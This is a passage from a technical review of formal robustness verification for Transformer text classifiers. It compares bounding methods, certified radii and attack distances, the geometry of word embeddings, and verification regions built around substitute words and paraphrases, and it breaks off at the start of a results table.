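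Taking the better of two planes at each point does not give a single plane. A verifier that kept both would have to follow twice as many cases after each product, and the number would grow exponentially. It therefore has to use one plane, and no single plane has a worst-case error near ab/4. For any plane, the heights at one pair of opposite corners have the same sum as the heights at the other pair, but on the saddle these two sums differ by ab. A plane above the saddle must therefore be off by at least ab/2 at one of the corners.

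Both planes, and any blend of them, have the same average error over the whole box, ab/4, so the best blend depends on how the rest of the network uses the product.

### Softmax and depth

Softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. Shi and colleagues bound each exponential with lines, add those lines to bound the sum, bound the sum's reciprocal with lines, and treat the division as another product. Multiplying the weights by the values requires a third round of products, and each of these steps adds error.

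Even with exact arithmetic, uncertain scores quickly make the weights uncertain. If each of two scores can be anywhere from −1 to 1, the weight on either word can range from 0.12 to 0.88. With scores from −3 to 3, it can range from 0.002 to 0.998, so the bounds place almost no limit on how the layer divides its attention between the two words.

Each layer's errors widen the ranges that the next layer starts from, and the error in bounding a product of two variables grows with the product of their widths. In a hypothetical network where each layer turns a range of width w into one of width w + w², a width of 0.1 grows to only 0.14 after three layers, but a width of 1 grows to 42. A starting range ten times as wide therefore produces bounds about 300 times as wide. This is why certificates for deep networks tend to fail abruptly as the radius grows.

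In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026) report such a breakdown for a small attention network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They used CROWN, the linear-relaxation method that Shi and colleagues had built on, and let every pixel change by up to ε on a scale from 0 to 1. CROWN's average lower bound on the margin was 1.9 at ε = 0.02, −8.3 at 0.03 and −74.5 at 0.05. A tighter method proved an average lower bound of −2.1 at 0.05, so CROWN's bound there was loose by at least 72 points on average.

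For text, the best evidence of this compounding comes from the study by Shi and colleagues, where the certified radius shrinks several-fold as the model deepens from one layer to three, while the distance to the nearest label-changing word stays about the same. This doesn't prove that the bounds became looser. Shi and colleagues did not measure the distance to the decision boundary, which could have moved closer to the input in the empty space between words. An attack on arbitrary points of the embedding space would have put an upper limit on that distance, but they searched only words.

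The one-layer results limit how much of the gap empty space can explain. On Yelp, the one-layer certificate covers 48 per cent of the ℓ2 distance to the nearest label-changing word, so the discreteness ratio must be at least 0.48. If the discreteness ratio were the same at three layers, where the certificate covers 6.6 per cent, the looseness ratio would be between 0.07 and 0.14. Loose bounds would then account for at least 73 per cent of the gap on a logarithmic scale. In ℓ1, the same reasoning gives a minimum of only 49 per cent. Both figures treat averages as if they came from a single input, and both depend on the untested assumption that the discreteness ratio is the same at one and three layers.

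### Better planes for the products

Liu and colleagues' method, BuFFeT, looks for a better plane for each product. The lower of two planes U₁ and U₂ equals U₁ − relu(U₁ − U₂). BuFFeT replaces this relu with a line of slope α, which gives the plane (1 − α)U₁ + αU₂. This plane is a valid upper bound for every α between 0 and 1, and α = 0 gives Shi and colleagues' plane. The fast version of BuFFeT sets each α to 0 or 1 by the same area rule as for ordinary relus. The slow version adjusts all of them together with Adam, a standard optimiser for training neural networks, to raise the bound on the final margin.

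They tested both versions on ten sentiment classifiers. Eight were Transformers with one, two, three or six layers, trained on SST or Yelp, and two were TinyBERT models, which are compact four-layer variants of BERT. The verifier ran 140 tasks on each model, searching in each task for the largest ℓ1 radius it could certify around a single word.

With one layer, BuFFeT barely improves on the 2020 method. With six layers, the fast version certifies up to 1.8 times the radius and the slow version up to 3.6 times. For TinyBERT, the largest gain is about 2.7 times. This growth with depth is consistent with errors compounding, because a tighter bound on a product in an early layer narrows the ranges in all later layers.

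The factors are best cases, however, and the paper gives no averages. A small additional test on the three-layer SST model compared bounds on the margin at a fixed radius. Tuning the planes raised the bound by an average of 0.46 per cent. A tighter softmax relaxation by Wei and colleagues raised it by 1.18 per cent, and the two together raised it by 1.61 per cent. Gains in margin don't translate directly into gains in radius, but such small numbers suggest that the large factors are unusual, at least at three layers.

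The paper also reports no attack distances, so it doesn't show how much of the gap BuFFeT closes. Shi and colleagues' three-layer Yelp model had an ℓ1 gap of 53 to 1. Even if BuFFeT's best improvement factor applied to that model, which is an optimistic assumption, the gap would still be about 15 to 1.

The improvement takes much more computing time. For the six-layer SST model, the slow version takes 974 seconds per task on average, compared with 11 for the 2020 method. One task covers one word, so a 20-word sentence would take more than five hours. The fast version takes only about 13 seconds per task, but it sometimes certifies less than the 2020 method. The slow version also certified less on one task.

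All these comparisons use the method of Shi and colleagues as the baseline. Liu and colleagues call it the state of the art, but they also cite DeepT (Bonaert and colleagues, 2021) as work on faster and more precise certification. DeepT represents the numbers in a network with zonotopes, which write each number as a combination of shared unknowns, so two numbers that depend on the same unknown stay linked through later layers. According to *Are Transformers More Robust?* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022), DeepT also reduces the number of unknowns to save time and enforces that the softmax weights sum to 1, a constraint that separate bounds on each weight ignore. Without a direct comparison, it is unclear how much BuFFeT adds to what DeepT could already certify.

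### An exact bound for softmax

Rezazadeh and Davoodi removed the error of the softmax step altogether. When a verifier reaches softmax, it typically has a separate range for each of K scores. It also has a coefficient for each weight, which describes how much that weight contributes to the margin. It then needs the lowest possible value of the weighted sum

c₁·w₁ + c₂·w₂ + … + c_K·w_K

where the w's are the softmax weights. Earlier methods relaxed softmax first and brought in the coefficients afterwards. Rezazadeh and Davoodi compute the minimum itself.

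If all scores but one stay fixed, the sum only rises, only falls or stays constant as the remaining score increases, so its minimum is at one end of that score's range. Repeating the argument for every score shows that the overall minimum is at a corner of the box of scores. With K scores, the box has 2ᴷ corners, which is too many to try, but most of them can't be the minimum. The sum is lowest when as much weight as possible is on the words with the smallest coefficients. If the words are sorted from smallest coefficient to largest, the scores up to some cut-off therefore take their highest values and the rest take their lowest. There are K + 1 possible cut-offs, so for 128 words the method checks 129 candidates.

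They also prove that no valid method can give a higher lower bound if it uses only the coefficients and the separate score ranges. Such a bound has to hold for every combination of scores in the ranges, including the worst one, and their method returns the exact value for that combination.

For two words with coefficients −1 and 1 and scores between −1 and 1, the lowest possible sum is −0.76, reached when the first score is 1 and the second is −1. But if both scores depend on the same input and are always equal, each weight is one half and the sum is always 0. The bound of −0.76 is then entirely slack, and no method that uses only the two ranges could detect this. A tighter bound has to use the connection between the scores, or between the scores and the values.

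These connections matter more than softmax. Rezazadeh and Davoodi generated random attention problems and compared each lower bound with the lowest margin an attack found. With four words, the average gap was 0.52 for the softmax relaxation of Wei and colleagues and 0.46 for the exact method. With 128 words, the gaps were 0.68 and 0.54. The exact method left between 80 and 87 per cent of the gap at every length they tested. Some of what remained may be due to the attack missing the true minimum.

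They also broke down the gap between the bound and the true minimum on tiny problems, where a dense grid of inputs gives a close estimate of that minimum. For a single attention row, the softmax relaxation contributed 0.048, treating the scores as independent added another 0.048, and bounding the values separately from the scores added 0.157. In a problem with two rows, the softmax relaxation contributed 0.168 and treating the scores as independent added 0.228. The remaining 0.151 came from letting each row have its own worst case, even though no single input produces both. In a third problem, which had a ReLU layer after the attention, that layer's relaxation caused the entire measured gap of 0.625.

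A tighter softmax bound can certify many more inputs, all of which the older method missed because its bounds were too loose. On images of zeros and ones at ε = 0.03, CROWN certified 20.3 per cent of the correctly classified images, while Vertex-CROWN, which combines CROWN with the exact softmax bound, certified 77.8 per cent. CROWN's bounds were therefore too loose for at least 57.5 per cent of these images. With all ten digits at ε = 0.02, the certified share rose only from 3.3 to 12.9 per cent. These were image classifiers with a single attention layer, so the percentages don't apply to text classifiers.

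### Splitting the region

Branch and bound removes slack by cutting a problem into pieces and bounding each piece separately. In the toy classifier, interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 3 + p − 2q for x between p and q, if p is not negative. The true minimum on that piece is 3 − q, so the slack is q − p, the width of the piece. For x between −2 and 2, a single interval calculation gives a lower bound of −2, so the proof fails. Cutting this range at 0, 1 and 1.5 produces four pieces with lower bounds of 2, 1, 1 and 0.5. All are positive, so even interval arithmetic can certify a radius of 2. Finer cuts bring the certified radius arbitrarily close to 3.

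Splitting the input region quickly becomes impractical in an embedding, because halving each of 50 coordinates produces 2⁵⁰ pieces, about a million billion. Verifiers often split the network's nonlinear operations instead. If a relu's input could be positive or negative, they handle the two cases separately, since the relu is exactly linear in each. The number of cases can still double with every split, but a good verifier splits only where the bounds are too loose. GenBaB, from 2025, extends this approach to other nonlinear operations, including those in Transformers.

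With unlimited time, branch and bound would settle every input and show exactly how loose the bounds are. In practice it runs out of time even on tiny attention networks. Rezazadeh and Davoodi gave a branch-and-bound verifier ten minutes for each of 24 problems with four tokens (the counterpart of four words) and vectors of 32 numbers. It certified seven and gave no answer for the other 17. Plain CROWN certified only two of the 24, but Vertex-CROWN certified 12 in a fraction of a second each, so at least five of the 17 unanswered problems were safe.

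Branch and bound does much better on image networks without attention. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of six convolutional classifiers, all trained to be easy to certify. The competition's winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 tasks and left 5 per cent undecided. One of the classifiers was correct on 83.5 per cent of images and certified on 66.0 per cent, with 6.6 per cent undecided. Its true robust accuracy must therefore lie between 66.0 and 72.6 per cent, so most of the gap between accuracy and certified accuracy reflects real vulnerability. For a wider network, 14.3 per cent remained undecided.

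Nobody has published such a breakdown for a text Transformer of realistic size. Liao and colleagues came closest to exact answers for attention, but their network uses driving data to predict whether a car is about to leave its lane. They replaced softmax with sparsemax, a similar function made of linear pieces, so that a standard optimisation solver could represent the network exactly. Accuracy was 98.3 per cent with sparsemax and 98.0 per cent with softmax. Given enough time, the solver finds the exact distance to the decision boundary.

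The network had one layer, two attention heads and about 1,600 neurons. Only the last of ten time steps could change, yet the problem still had about 2,500 yes-or-no variables. Two speed-ups reduced the average solving time on five test inputs from 2,367 to 223 seconds. In a larger comparison, some inputs remained unsolved after an hour.

Within an ℓ1 radius of 0.01, 69 of 100 tests of such Transformers were safe. In the other 31, the boundary was 0.0041 away on average. These distances are exact, so they contain no slack from relaxation. Liao and colleagues didn't compare them with linear relaxation bounds on the same inputs, which would have given the looseness ratio for each one.

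### Models out of reach

The methods with the least slack work only on the smallest networks. The table lists the largest attention models in these studies, with the time each verifier took or was allowed.

| Method | Largest attention model | What may change | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear relaxation, as run by Liu and colleagues | 6 layers, text | One word | 8 to 11 seconds per task |
| Slow version of BuFFeT, Liu and colleagues | 6 layers, text | One word | 11 to 16 minutes per task |
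| CROWN with exact softmax, Rezazadeh and Davoodi | 1 layer, images | Every pixel | About 1 second per image |
| Branch and bound, Ladner and colleagues | 3 layers, images | Every pixel | Limit of 100 seconds per image |
| Exact solver, Liao and colleagues | 1 layer, driving data | One of ten time steps | Minutes to more than an hour |

Difficulty depends more on how many operations remain uncertain within the region, and how strongly they interact, than on the number of parameters. The competition also includes an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and some of its tasks change only a single pixel. Attention makes every word's output depend on every other word, so a change to one word soon makes most of the network uncertain.

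Even the networks in the table are easier to verify than ordinary Transformers. Like Shi and colleagues, both Liu and colleagues and Liao and colleagues leave out the division in layer normalisation. The competition's image Transformers use batch normalisation instead, which divides by a constant after training. None of these results covers the full-size BERT models that many text classifiers still use. The smaller of the two original BERT models has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, while TinyBERT has four layers and vectors of 312 numbers.

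Another approach is to verify only the last part of a classifier. In the competition's safeNLP benchmark, a large pre-trained encoder turns each sentence into a vector, which the benchmark reduces to 30 numbers. A network with a single hidden layer of 128 units then classifies it. Verifiers get 20 seconds per task for this network. A certificate covers a region of vectors but does not show which sentences the encoder maps into that region.

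Verification of large language models is further off, although work has begun. The competition report cites *ZonoGPT* (2026), a paper by Duong, Le and Nguyen on the kind of zonotope bounds needed to verify large GPT models. According to Rezazadeh and Davoodi, existing guarantees for such models are of a different type. Some certify an external filter that checks a prompt with parts erased. Others are statistical and cover prompts drawn from a given distribution, or come from monitoring the model's actions while it runs. None of these guarantees bounds the model's own worst-case output over a region of inputs, so none gives a certified radius to compare with an attack.

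## How much comes from words being isolated points in embedding space?

Any gap that would remain with a perfect verifier and a perfect attack comes from the empty space between words. In Shi and colleagues' one-layer Yelp model, the certified bound and the distance to the nearest label-changing word differ by a factor of 2.1 in ℓ2 and 7.7 in ℓ1, so empty space can explain at most that much. It could therefore explain a much larger gap in ℓ1 than in ℓ2, even though the words and the network are the same.

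### An almost empty ball

A vocabulary of 10,000 words occupies 10,000 points of the embedding space, and a ball around any one of them contains infinitely many points. In high dimensions, nearly all the volume of a ball lies close to its surface. If 10,000 words were spread evenly through a ball of radius 1 around a given word in 256 dimensions, the closest one to that word would typically be about 0.96 away. A ball of radius 0.9 around the same word would take up about two trillionths of the volume and almost certainly contain no other word.

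Real word vectors are spread unevenly. Related words form clusters, so some words have close neighbours, but the space around and between the clusters is still empty.

A certificate has to hold at every point of the ball, including the one where the margin is smallest. If the margin changes linearly, that point in an ℓ2 ball lies on the surface, in the direction in which the margin falls fastest. A substitute word could be there only if its displacement from the original word matched that direction in every coordinate. The certificate is correct, but it also covers changes that no substitution can make.

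### A linear classifier with every word tried

A linear classifier isolates the effect of discreteness. Its margin is a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant, so the certified radius equals the distance to the decision boundary and the looseness ratio is 1. If an attacker tries every word at one position, the search ratio is also 1, and the whole gap comes from words being isolated points.

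Let the margin be m and let w be the vector of weights for the word being replaced. The boundary distance in ℓ2 is

r = m / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the ℓ2 length of w. Suppose a replacement word lies at distance L, and let c be the cosine of the angle between its displacement and the most damaging direction. The cosine is 1 if the two directions coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. The replacement lowers the margin by ‖w‖·L·c, so it changes the label only if

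L ≥ r / c

A word in exactly the most damaging direction reaches the boundary at distance r. A word with a cosine of 0.5 to that direction has to be twice as far away to reach it, and a word with a negative cosine raises the margin at any distance.

In 256 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.06 in size. Among 10,000 words in random directions, the one best aligned with the direction to the nearest boundary point, at distance r, has a cosine of about 0.24. A word therefore has to be at least about 4r away to change the label. If all the words are 3r away, none of them changes the label, but the certificate still covers none of them because it can't extend beyond r.

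A larger vocabulary hardly helps the attacker. With 400,000 words the best cosine rises only to about 0.29, and reaching 0.5 would take more than 10¹⁷ words. The same calculation for 10,000 random directions shows that the number of dimensions matters far more.

| Dimensions | Best cosine | Closest possible label-changing word, in boundary distances |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.99 | about 1 |
| 50 | 0.51 | about 2 |
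| 100 | 0.37 | about 3 |
| 256 | 0.24 | about 4 |
| 768 | 0.14 | about 7 |

The gap widens further if the certificate lets every word in a text move at once and measures the combined ℓ2 length of the shifts. In a text of 25 words with equally large weights, if one word alone would have to move by 1 to reach the boundary, all 25 moving together need a combined shift of only 0.2. An attacker who swaps real words can't make 25 tiny moves. If the replacements all lie at distance 1 and their shifts have a cosine of 0.24 with the direction toward the boundary, the attacker needs five swaps, with a combined length of about 2.2. That is about 11 times the distance to the boundary, even though the bound is exact and the search is complete.

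### Why trained embeddings do better

Random directions are a pessimistic model of a trained embedding. In the 256 dimensions that Shi and colleagues used, random directions would put the boundary at most about 24 per cent as far away as the nearest label-changing word. But their certified radii alone are 48 per cent of the distance to that word for the one-layer Yelp model and 69 per cent for the one-layer SST model. Some words must therefore lie much closer to the damaging direction than they would by chance.

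Training probably explains this. Shi and colleagues trained their models from scratch on sentiment labels. In a linear sentiment classifier, each training step moves the vectors of a review's words along w if the review is positive and the opposite way if it is negative. Words such as "great" and "terrible" therefore drift apart along w, the direction that most affects the classifier's output. The drift needn't be large. If two words differ by a random displacement of length 1 and a learned displacement of 0.55 along w, the cosine between their total difference and w is about 0.48.

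If a general-purpose embedding stays fixed while the classifier trains, training can't align its words with the damaging direction. The words line up with that direction only to the extent that the original embedding already encoded the distinction the classifier needs. The same certificate could therefore look worse on a fixed embedding even if the bounds were equally tight.

### How the norm changes the gap

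The most damaging point also depends on the norm. For a linear margin, the most damaging change in ℓ1 puts everything into the coordinate with the largest weight, while in ℓ∞ it shifts every coordinate by the same amount. Swapping one word for another instead changes all the coordinates by different amounts.

Suppose a linear classifier has weights 1, 2 and 2 and a margin of 9, and a replacement word lowers the three coordinates by 1, 2 and 2. The margin falls by 1 + 4 + 4 = 9, so the word lies on the boundary. In ℓ2, the boundary and the word are both 3 away, so the exact certificate covers 100 per cent of the distance to the word. In ℓ1, the boundary is 9/2 = 4.5 away and the word is 5 away. In ℓ∞, the distances are 9/5 = 1.8 and 2. The exact certificate therefore covers only 90 per cent of the distance in these two norms. With 256 normally distributed weights and a word at the boundary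 point nearest in ℓ2, it covers about 40 per cent in ℓ1 and ℓ∞.

The one-layer Yelp model shows the same pattern. When the norm changes from ℓ2 to ℓ1, the average distance to the nearest label-changing word grows 13.8-fold but the certified radius grows 3.7-fold, so the radius falls from 48 to 13 per cent of that distance.

Geometry alone can produce a fall of this size. The ℓ1 length of 256 normally distributed numbers is about 12.8 times their ℓ2 length, and the maximum is 16 times, so a ratio of 13.8 is to be expected if a word swap changes most coordinates by comparable amounts. Moving from ℓ2 to ℓ1 increases the exact radius of a linear classifier by the ratio of ‖w‖ to the largest single weight. For normally distributed weights this ratio is about 5.2, which would lower the certified share from 48 to about 20 per cent. If the largest weight is 27 per cent of ‖w‖ instead of 19, the ratio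 is 3.7 and the share falls to 13 per cent.

This is an inference, because Shi and colleagues don't separate the causes and their models aren't linear. Their bounds might be looser in ℓ1. But the growth in certified radius from ℓ2 to ℓ1 barely changes with depth. For Yelp models with one, two and three layers, it is 3.7-fold, 3.4-fold and 3.9-fold, even though the radius itself shrinks with every layer. For SST it is between 5.9-fold and 6.3-fold at every depth. If looseness caused the difference between norms, one would expect that difference to change as the bounds deteriorate.

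If the bounds are equally loose in both norms, discreteness accounts for at least a factor of 3.7 in the 7.7-fold ℓ1 gap for the one-layer Yelp model, or 64 per cent on a logarithmic scale. With three layers, the gap grows to 53-fold and the minimum share falls to 32 per cent, because most of the added gap has other causes.

### When a radius excludes no substitution

A certified radius guarantees nothing about word substitution if it is smaller than the distance to the nearest other word, because the ball then contains only the original word. A larger radius may still exclude every sensible substitute, because the nearest word in the embedding is not necessarily a synonym.

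Whether a certified radius covers any word substitutions depends on how far apart the words are in embedding space. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) certifies 68.8 per cent of inputs at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.02 for a sentiment Transformer with 74 per cent accuracy. Loose bounds and real vulnerability together therefore account for at most 5.2 points at that radius. This small gap could mean that the model resists many substitutions or that hardly any words lie within 0.02 of each other.

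*Text-CRS* (2023), which certifies smoothed classifiers against several kinds of word edits, measured the ℓ2 distances from 65,713 words to their nearest neighbours in two common embeddings. In a 300-dimensional GloVe embedding, about 7 per cent of the words' three nearest neighbours lie within a distance of 0.2, an average of 0.21 neighbours per word. At least 79 per cent of the words therefore have no neighbour within 0.2, so a certificate with that radius is vacuous for them. In BERT's embedding, a radius of 2 covers about 53 per cent of the five nearest neighbours but only 11 per cent of the fifty nearest, which is on average two or three of the closest five words and about three of the next 45.

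Most work on embedding balls does not check whether the certified ball contains each word's permitted substitutes, according to *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (Chen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The paper's procedure finds the largest certified radius for each sentence, with every word allowed to move, and compares it with the largest distance from a word to any of its permitted substitutes. If the radius is at least as large, the certificate covers every combination of substitutes.

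Chen and colleagues also made the test easier to pass by training the embedding to pull related words together before they trained the classifier. In a model that predicts income from census records, the 50 nearest neighbours of "male" and of "female" all lie within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.0003, so a radius that would probably be vacuous in an ordinary embedding is useful here. The radius was large enough in 90 per cent of 50 test sentences for a Transformer with eight blocks, but in only 12 per cent for one with ten blocks and the same 88 per cent accuracy. They couldn't tell whether the larger model is less stable or just harder to verify.

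However, the substitutes are nearest neighbours in embedding space, and some are poor synonyms. In a second experiment, on toxic comments, the neighbours of offensive terms include word fragments.

### Embedding dimension and distance in GloVe

La Malfa and colleagues found that certified radii shrink sharply as the embedding dimension grows. For SST, with embeddings learned along with the classifier, the average radius fell from 0.278 of the embedding's diameter with 5 dimensions to 0.002 with 100.

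Part of this fall comes from expressing the radius as a fraction of the diameter, which grows with the square root of the number of dimensions, from 2.24 at 5 dimensions to 10 at 100. Before division by the diameter, the average radius falls 27-fold, from 0.623 to 0.023. The little evidence available suggests that distances between words grow more slowly than the diameter, in which case dividing by it overstates the fall. On the NEWS dataset, going from 50 to 100 dimensions lengthens the diameter by 41 per cent, but the average distance to a successful substitution rose by 9 per cent with GloVe and 33 per cent with GloVeTwitter.

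A linear classifier would lose some radius too. If the weights stay about the same size, having 20 times as many makes ‖w‖ about 4.5 times as long and shrinks the distance to the boundary by the same factor. The remaining sixfold fall on SST could come from larger weights or looser bounds. La Malfa and colleagues say their tools bound the network over a box drawn around the ball. The corners of such a box are 2.2 times as far from the centre as the ball's surface in 5 dimensions and 10 times as far in 100, so this step alone could reduce the radius by up to another factor of 4.5.

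The certified radius also falls much less steeply on other data. On IMDB the unscaled radius was 1.358 at 5 dimensions, rose to 2.134 at 10 and fell to 0.310 at 100. These figures cover only the certified radius, and a smaller radius need not widen the gap if the nearest label-changing word also moves closer. In the two NEWS comparisons, doubling the dimension narrowed the corrected gap by about a fifth with GloVe and widened it by about half with GloVeTwitter.

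La Malfa and colleagues also doubt that the distance between two words in GloVe shows how much replacing one with the other matters. GloVe places words close together if they occur in similar contexts, so "good" and "bad" can be close because both fit into "the movie was good/bad". They argue that distance is a reasonable guide to how similar two words are for the task when the embedding is learned along with a sentiment classifier, but that a single distance in GloVe loses too much information, especially with many dimensions.

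If "bad" is closer to "good" than "excellent" is, any ball centered on "good" that contains "excellent" also contains "bad". An accurate classifier should change its label when "bad" replaces "good", so even with a tighter bound, the certificate must stop short of "excellent", a harmless synonym.

Counter-fitting, which adjusts an embedding to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart, should reduce this problem. La Malfa and colleagues tested it on AG News. They measured radii in ℓ∞, where the diameter is 1 in any dimension. With learned embeddings, counter-fitting raised the average certified radius from 0.072 to 0.145 at 5 dimensions and from 0.026 to 0.088 at 10, but only from 0.011 to 0.015 at 100. With 50-dimensional GloVeTwitter vectors, the radius fell from 0.050 to 0.033.

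### Attacking the space between words

Projected gradient descent (PGD) on the continuous embeddings can separate the effect of discreteness from that of loose bounds, because the point it finds doesn't have to be a word. The attack starts at the original word vectors, takes a small step in the direction that reduces the margin fastest, moves the point back into the ball if it has left, and repeats.

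If the attack finds a point with a negative margin, the nearest boundary is at least as far away as the certified radius and no farther than that point. In the three-layer Yelp model, the average certified radius is 0.072 and the average distance to the nearest label-changing word is 1.090, both in ℓ2. Suppose a single input had these values and PGD changed its label at 0.144. The certified radius would then be at most twofold too small, and the word would be at least 7.6 times as far away as the boundary. If PGD succeeded only at 1.0, loose bounds would be the likelier explanation for the gap between the certified radius and the word, but a stronger attack might still find a closer point.

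Researchers already use such attacks to train text models. *NLP Verification* (2024) uses a customised PGD to find the worst points in chosen regions of a sentence embedding, then trains the classifier to label those points correctly. Running the same search on a trained model would help show why a certificate fails. It could also help with the ten-block Transformer of Chen and colleagues, because a label change inside the required ball around a sentence would prove that no verifier could certify that sentence.

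For very small networks, verifiers can determine whether a region of embedding space contains any point that violates the requirement. In the safeNLP benchmark, each task ends with either a proof for the whole region or a counterexample, unless the verifier runs out of time. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports many results of both kinds. A counterexample rules out loose bounds as the reason for the missing certificate, but it doesn't have to correspond to a sentence. Under the 2026 rules that Ladner and colleagues describe, the point must lie exactly inside the stated region and the organisers rerun the network on it, but they don't check whether it represents any text.

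*WARP* (2026) applies a weaker form of the test to much larger text models, DistilBERT and BERT. It repairs a model's mistakes on particular inputs, then uses a Lipschitz bound, a limit on how fast the model's output can change, to certify a radius around each repaired input. Random sampling around these inputs first found a different label at about 25 times the certified radius for DistilBERT and 250 to 400 times for BERT. *WARP* attributes the difference to the Lipschitz bound.

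However, random samples miss the most damaging direction for the same reason that random words do. Both models use 768-dimensional vectors. In that many dimensions, the best of 10,000 random directions would make a flat boundary seem about seven times farther away than it is. That would explain more than half of DistilBERT's factor of 25 on a logarithmic scale, but leave a factor of at least 35 unexplained for BERT. If the samples moved all the vectors of a 20-token sentence at once, they would overestimate the distance about 32-fold, enough to account for the whole DistilBERT result. A gradient attack would follow the damaging direction instead of relying on chance to find it, so it would give a much closer estimate of how loose the Lipschitz bound is.

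## Do regions built around actual substitutes fit text better?

A ball extends equally far in every direction, though a word's substitutes lie in only a few. Researchers can instead certify a region drawn around the substitutes. For a linear classifier, the right shape completely removes the effect of the empty space between words. But most verifiers use boxes, which bring much of that space back.

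### A box around four words

Jia and colleagues use the smallest axis-aligned box that holds a word and all its substitutes. In each coordinate, the box runs from the lowest value among these words to the highest.

Suppose "good" lies at (0, 0) in a two-dimensional embedding, and its permitted substitutes are "fine" at (2, 1), "nice" at (2, 2) and "great" at (4, 3). The box around these four points is 4 wide and 3 high, and nearly all of it is empty. If "bad" lies at (3, 1), the box contains it too. Let the margin at (x, y) be 1.5 − x + y.

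| Point | good | fine | nice | great | bad | empty corner (4, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 |

All four permitted words keep the label, yet no verifier can certify the box, because the margin really is negative in part of it.

The convex hull of the four words is the shape inside a rubber band stretched around them. Here it has an area of 2, compared with 12 for the box, and it leaves out "bad". A linear classifier's margin is lowest at a corner of the hull, and every corner is a word, so the lowest margin over this hull is 0.5, the same as over the words alone. With a nonlinear classifier, the margin can still fall below zero between the words.

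Turning the axes by 45 degrees also fixes the box, which then has an area of 3.5, leaves out "bad" and has a lowest margin of 0.5. Jia and colleagues get a similar effect through training. They pass each pre-trained word vector through a learned linear layer and a ReLU before drawing the box. Because training rewards tight bounds, the layer learns to arrange the words so that their hull is nearly a box.

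The order of these steps matters. If the layer computes y − x, applying it directly to the four permitted words gives results between −1 and 0. Drawing the box first widens that range to between −4 and 3.

### More dimensions and more positions

Jia and colleagues start from 300-dimensional GloVe vectors and allow up to eight substitutes per word. The convex hull of a word and its eight substitutes has at most eight dimensions, so it has no volume in the 300-dimensional space, while a box around the same points usually has some width in all 300 dimensions.

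A linear margin shows the cost. If the substitutes are scattered at random around the original word, the worst point of the box lowers the margin by more than the worst substitute does. On average, it does so by a factor of

‖w‖₁ / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and ‖w‖ is their ℓ2 length. For normally distributed weights, this factor is about 1.3 in two dimensions, 5.6 in 50 and 14 in 300. Real substitutes aren't scattered at random, and the learned layer exists to reduce this factor, so 14 is a pessimistic figure.

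The fit also depends on how many words the attacker may change. One box per word fits an attacker who may replace every word, as in the work of Jia and colleagues, apart from the excess in each box. If the attacker may change only a few words, the boxes allow far too much, because they let all the words change at once.

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, designed a region for this case. Their example is the sentence "you 've seen them a million times ." with up to three typos, each replacing a letter with one nearby on the keyboard. They count 2,951 altered versions, which is the total if each of the 26 letters has one possible replacement (26 versions with one typo, 325 with two and 2,600 with three). A box around all of them also contains every version with more typos, for a total of 2²⁶, or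 about 67 million.

Huang and colleagues start with the hull of the original sentence and its one-typo versions, then stretch it threefold away from the original. The result, which they call a simplex, has only 27 corners but contains all 2,951 versions with up to three typos. If each letter has only one possible replacement, it contains none with four or more. The corners other than the original no longer correspond to texts, because at each one a single letter has moved three times the distance to its replacement.

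Suppose a 25-word text has a linear margin of 4, and the attacker may change three words. The worst replacement lowers the margin by 1 at one position, 0.5 at another, 0.4 at a third and 0.2 at each of the other 22. Any three substitutions can therefore lower the margin by at most 1.9. The simplex allows a drop of up to 3, three times the largest single effect. This is below the margin, so the simplex still certifies the text. A region that lets all 25 words change at once allows a drop of at least 6.3, which is too large to certify it.

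Huang and colleagues find each first-layer neuron's exact range over the simplex by running the 27 corners through that layer, without constructing the simplex itself. This works because each neuron applies a function that never decreases to a weighted sum, so its highest and lowest values occur at corners. From the second layer on, they use ordinary interval arithmetic, which usually gives ranges wider than the true ones.

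### From substitutes to paraphrases

The paraphrases of a sentence can't all be listed the way a word's few substitutes can. In *NLP Verification*, Casadio and colleagues generate some paraphrases automatically and draw a box around their sentence-encoder embeddings. They use "embedding gap" to mean the mismatch between such regions and the sentences they are meant to represent.

They chose two datasets in which a classifier has to pick out queries that a chatbot should recognise for safety reasons. R-U-A-Robot contains 3,400 queries that call, or may call, for the chatbot to disclose that it isn't human, and 3,400 that don't. The Medical dataset contains 1,417 medical queries and 1,500 others.

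Casadio and colleagues alter these queries in three ways. Typing errors turn "Are you a robot?" into "Are you a ronot?". Word-level changes delete, repeat or reorder words, or alter a verb. They also rephrase whole sentences with Polyjuice, a language model built to produce variants of a sentence, and Vicuna, a chatbot. A pre-trained encoder turns each version into a vector, and a small network classifies a 30-number input. They rotate the axes to align with the directions in which the sentences vary most, then take the smallest box around a query and its altered versions as the region to verify.

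Casadio and colleagues would prefer convex hulls, but the number of steps needed to construct one grows roughly as p^(m/2) for p points in m dimensions. For 17 points in 30 dimensions, that is about 3 × 10¹⁸ steps. Huang and colleagues avoid this computation because their method needs only the corners, but most of the verifiers that Casadio and colleagues used require a box.

For comparison, they also tested cubes centred on each query, and one large box around all the training queries of the class. They shrank the large box until it contained no training sentence from the other class. To exclude each of those sentences, they moved one side of the box just far enough, choosing the side that excluded the fewest sentences from the class itself. In the example with four words, this rule would exclude "bad" by moving the right-hand side to just below 3, which would also exclude "great". The corner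 near (3, 0) would still have a negative margin, so the smaller box would fail too.

### Easy to verify or useful to verify

Two percentages describe each set of regions. One is the share of regions that a verifier proves safe, and the other is the share of newly generated sentences that fall inside at least one region, proved safe or not. The results below are for classifiers without robust training. ERAN is a fast verifier based on relaxation, and Marabou is slower but can settle every case given enough time.

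| Dataset and region | Average volume | Verified by ERAN | Verified by Marabou | New sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
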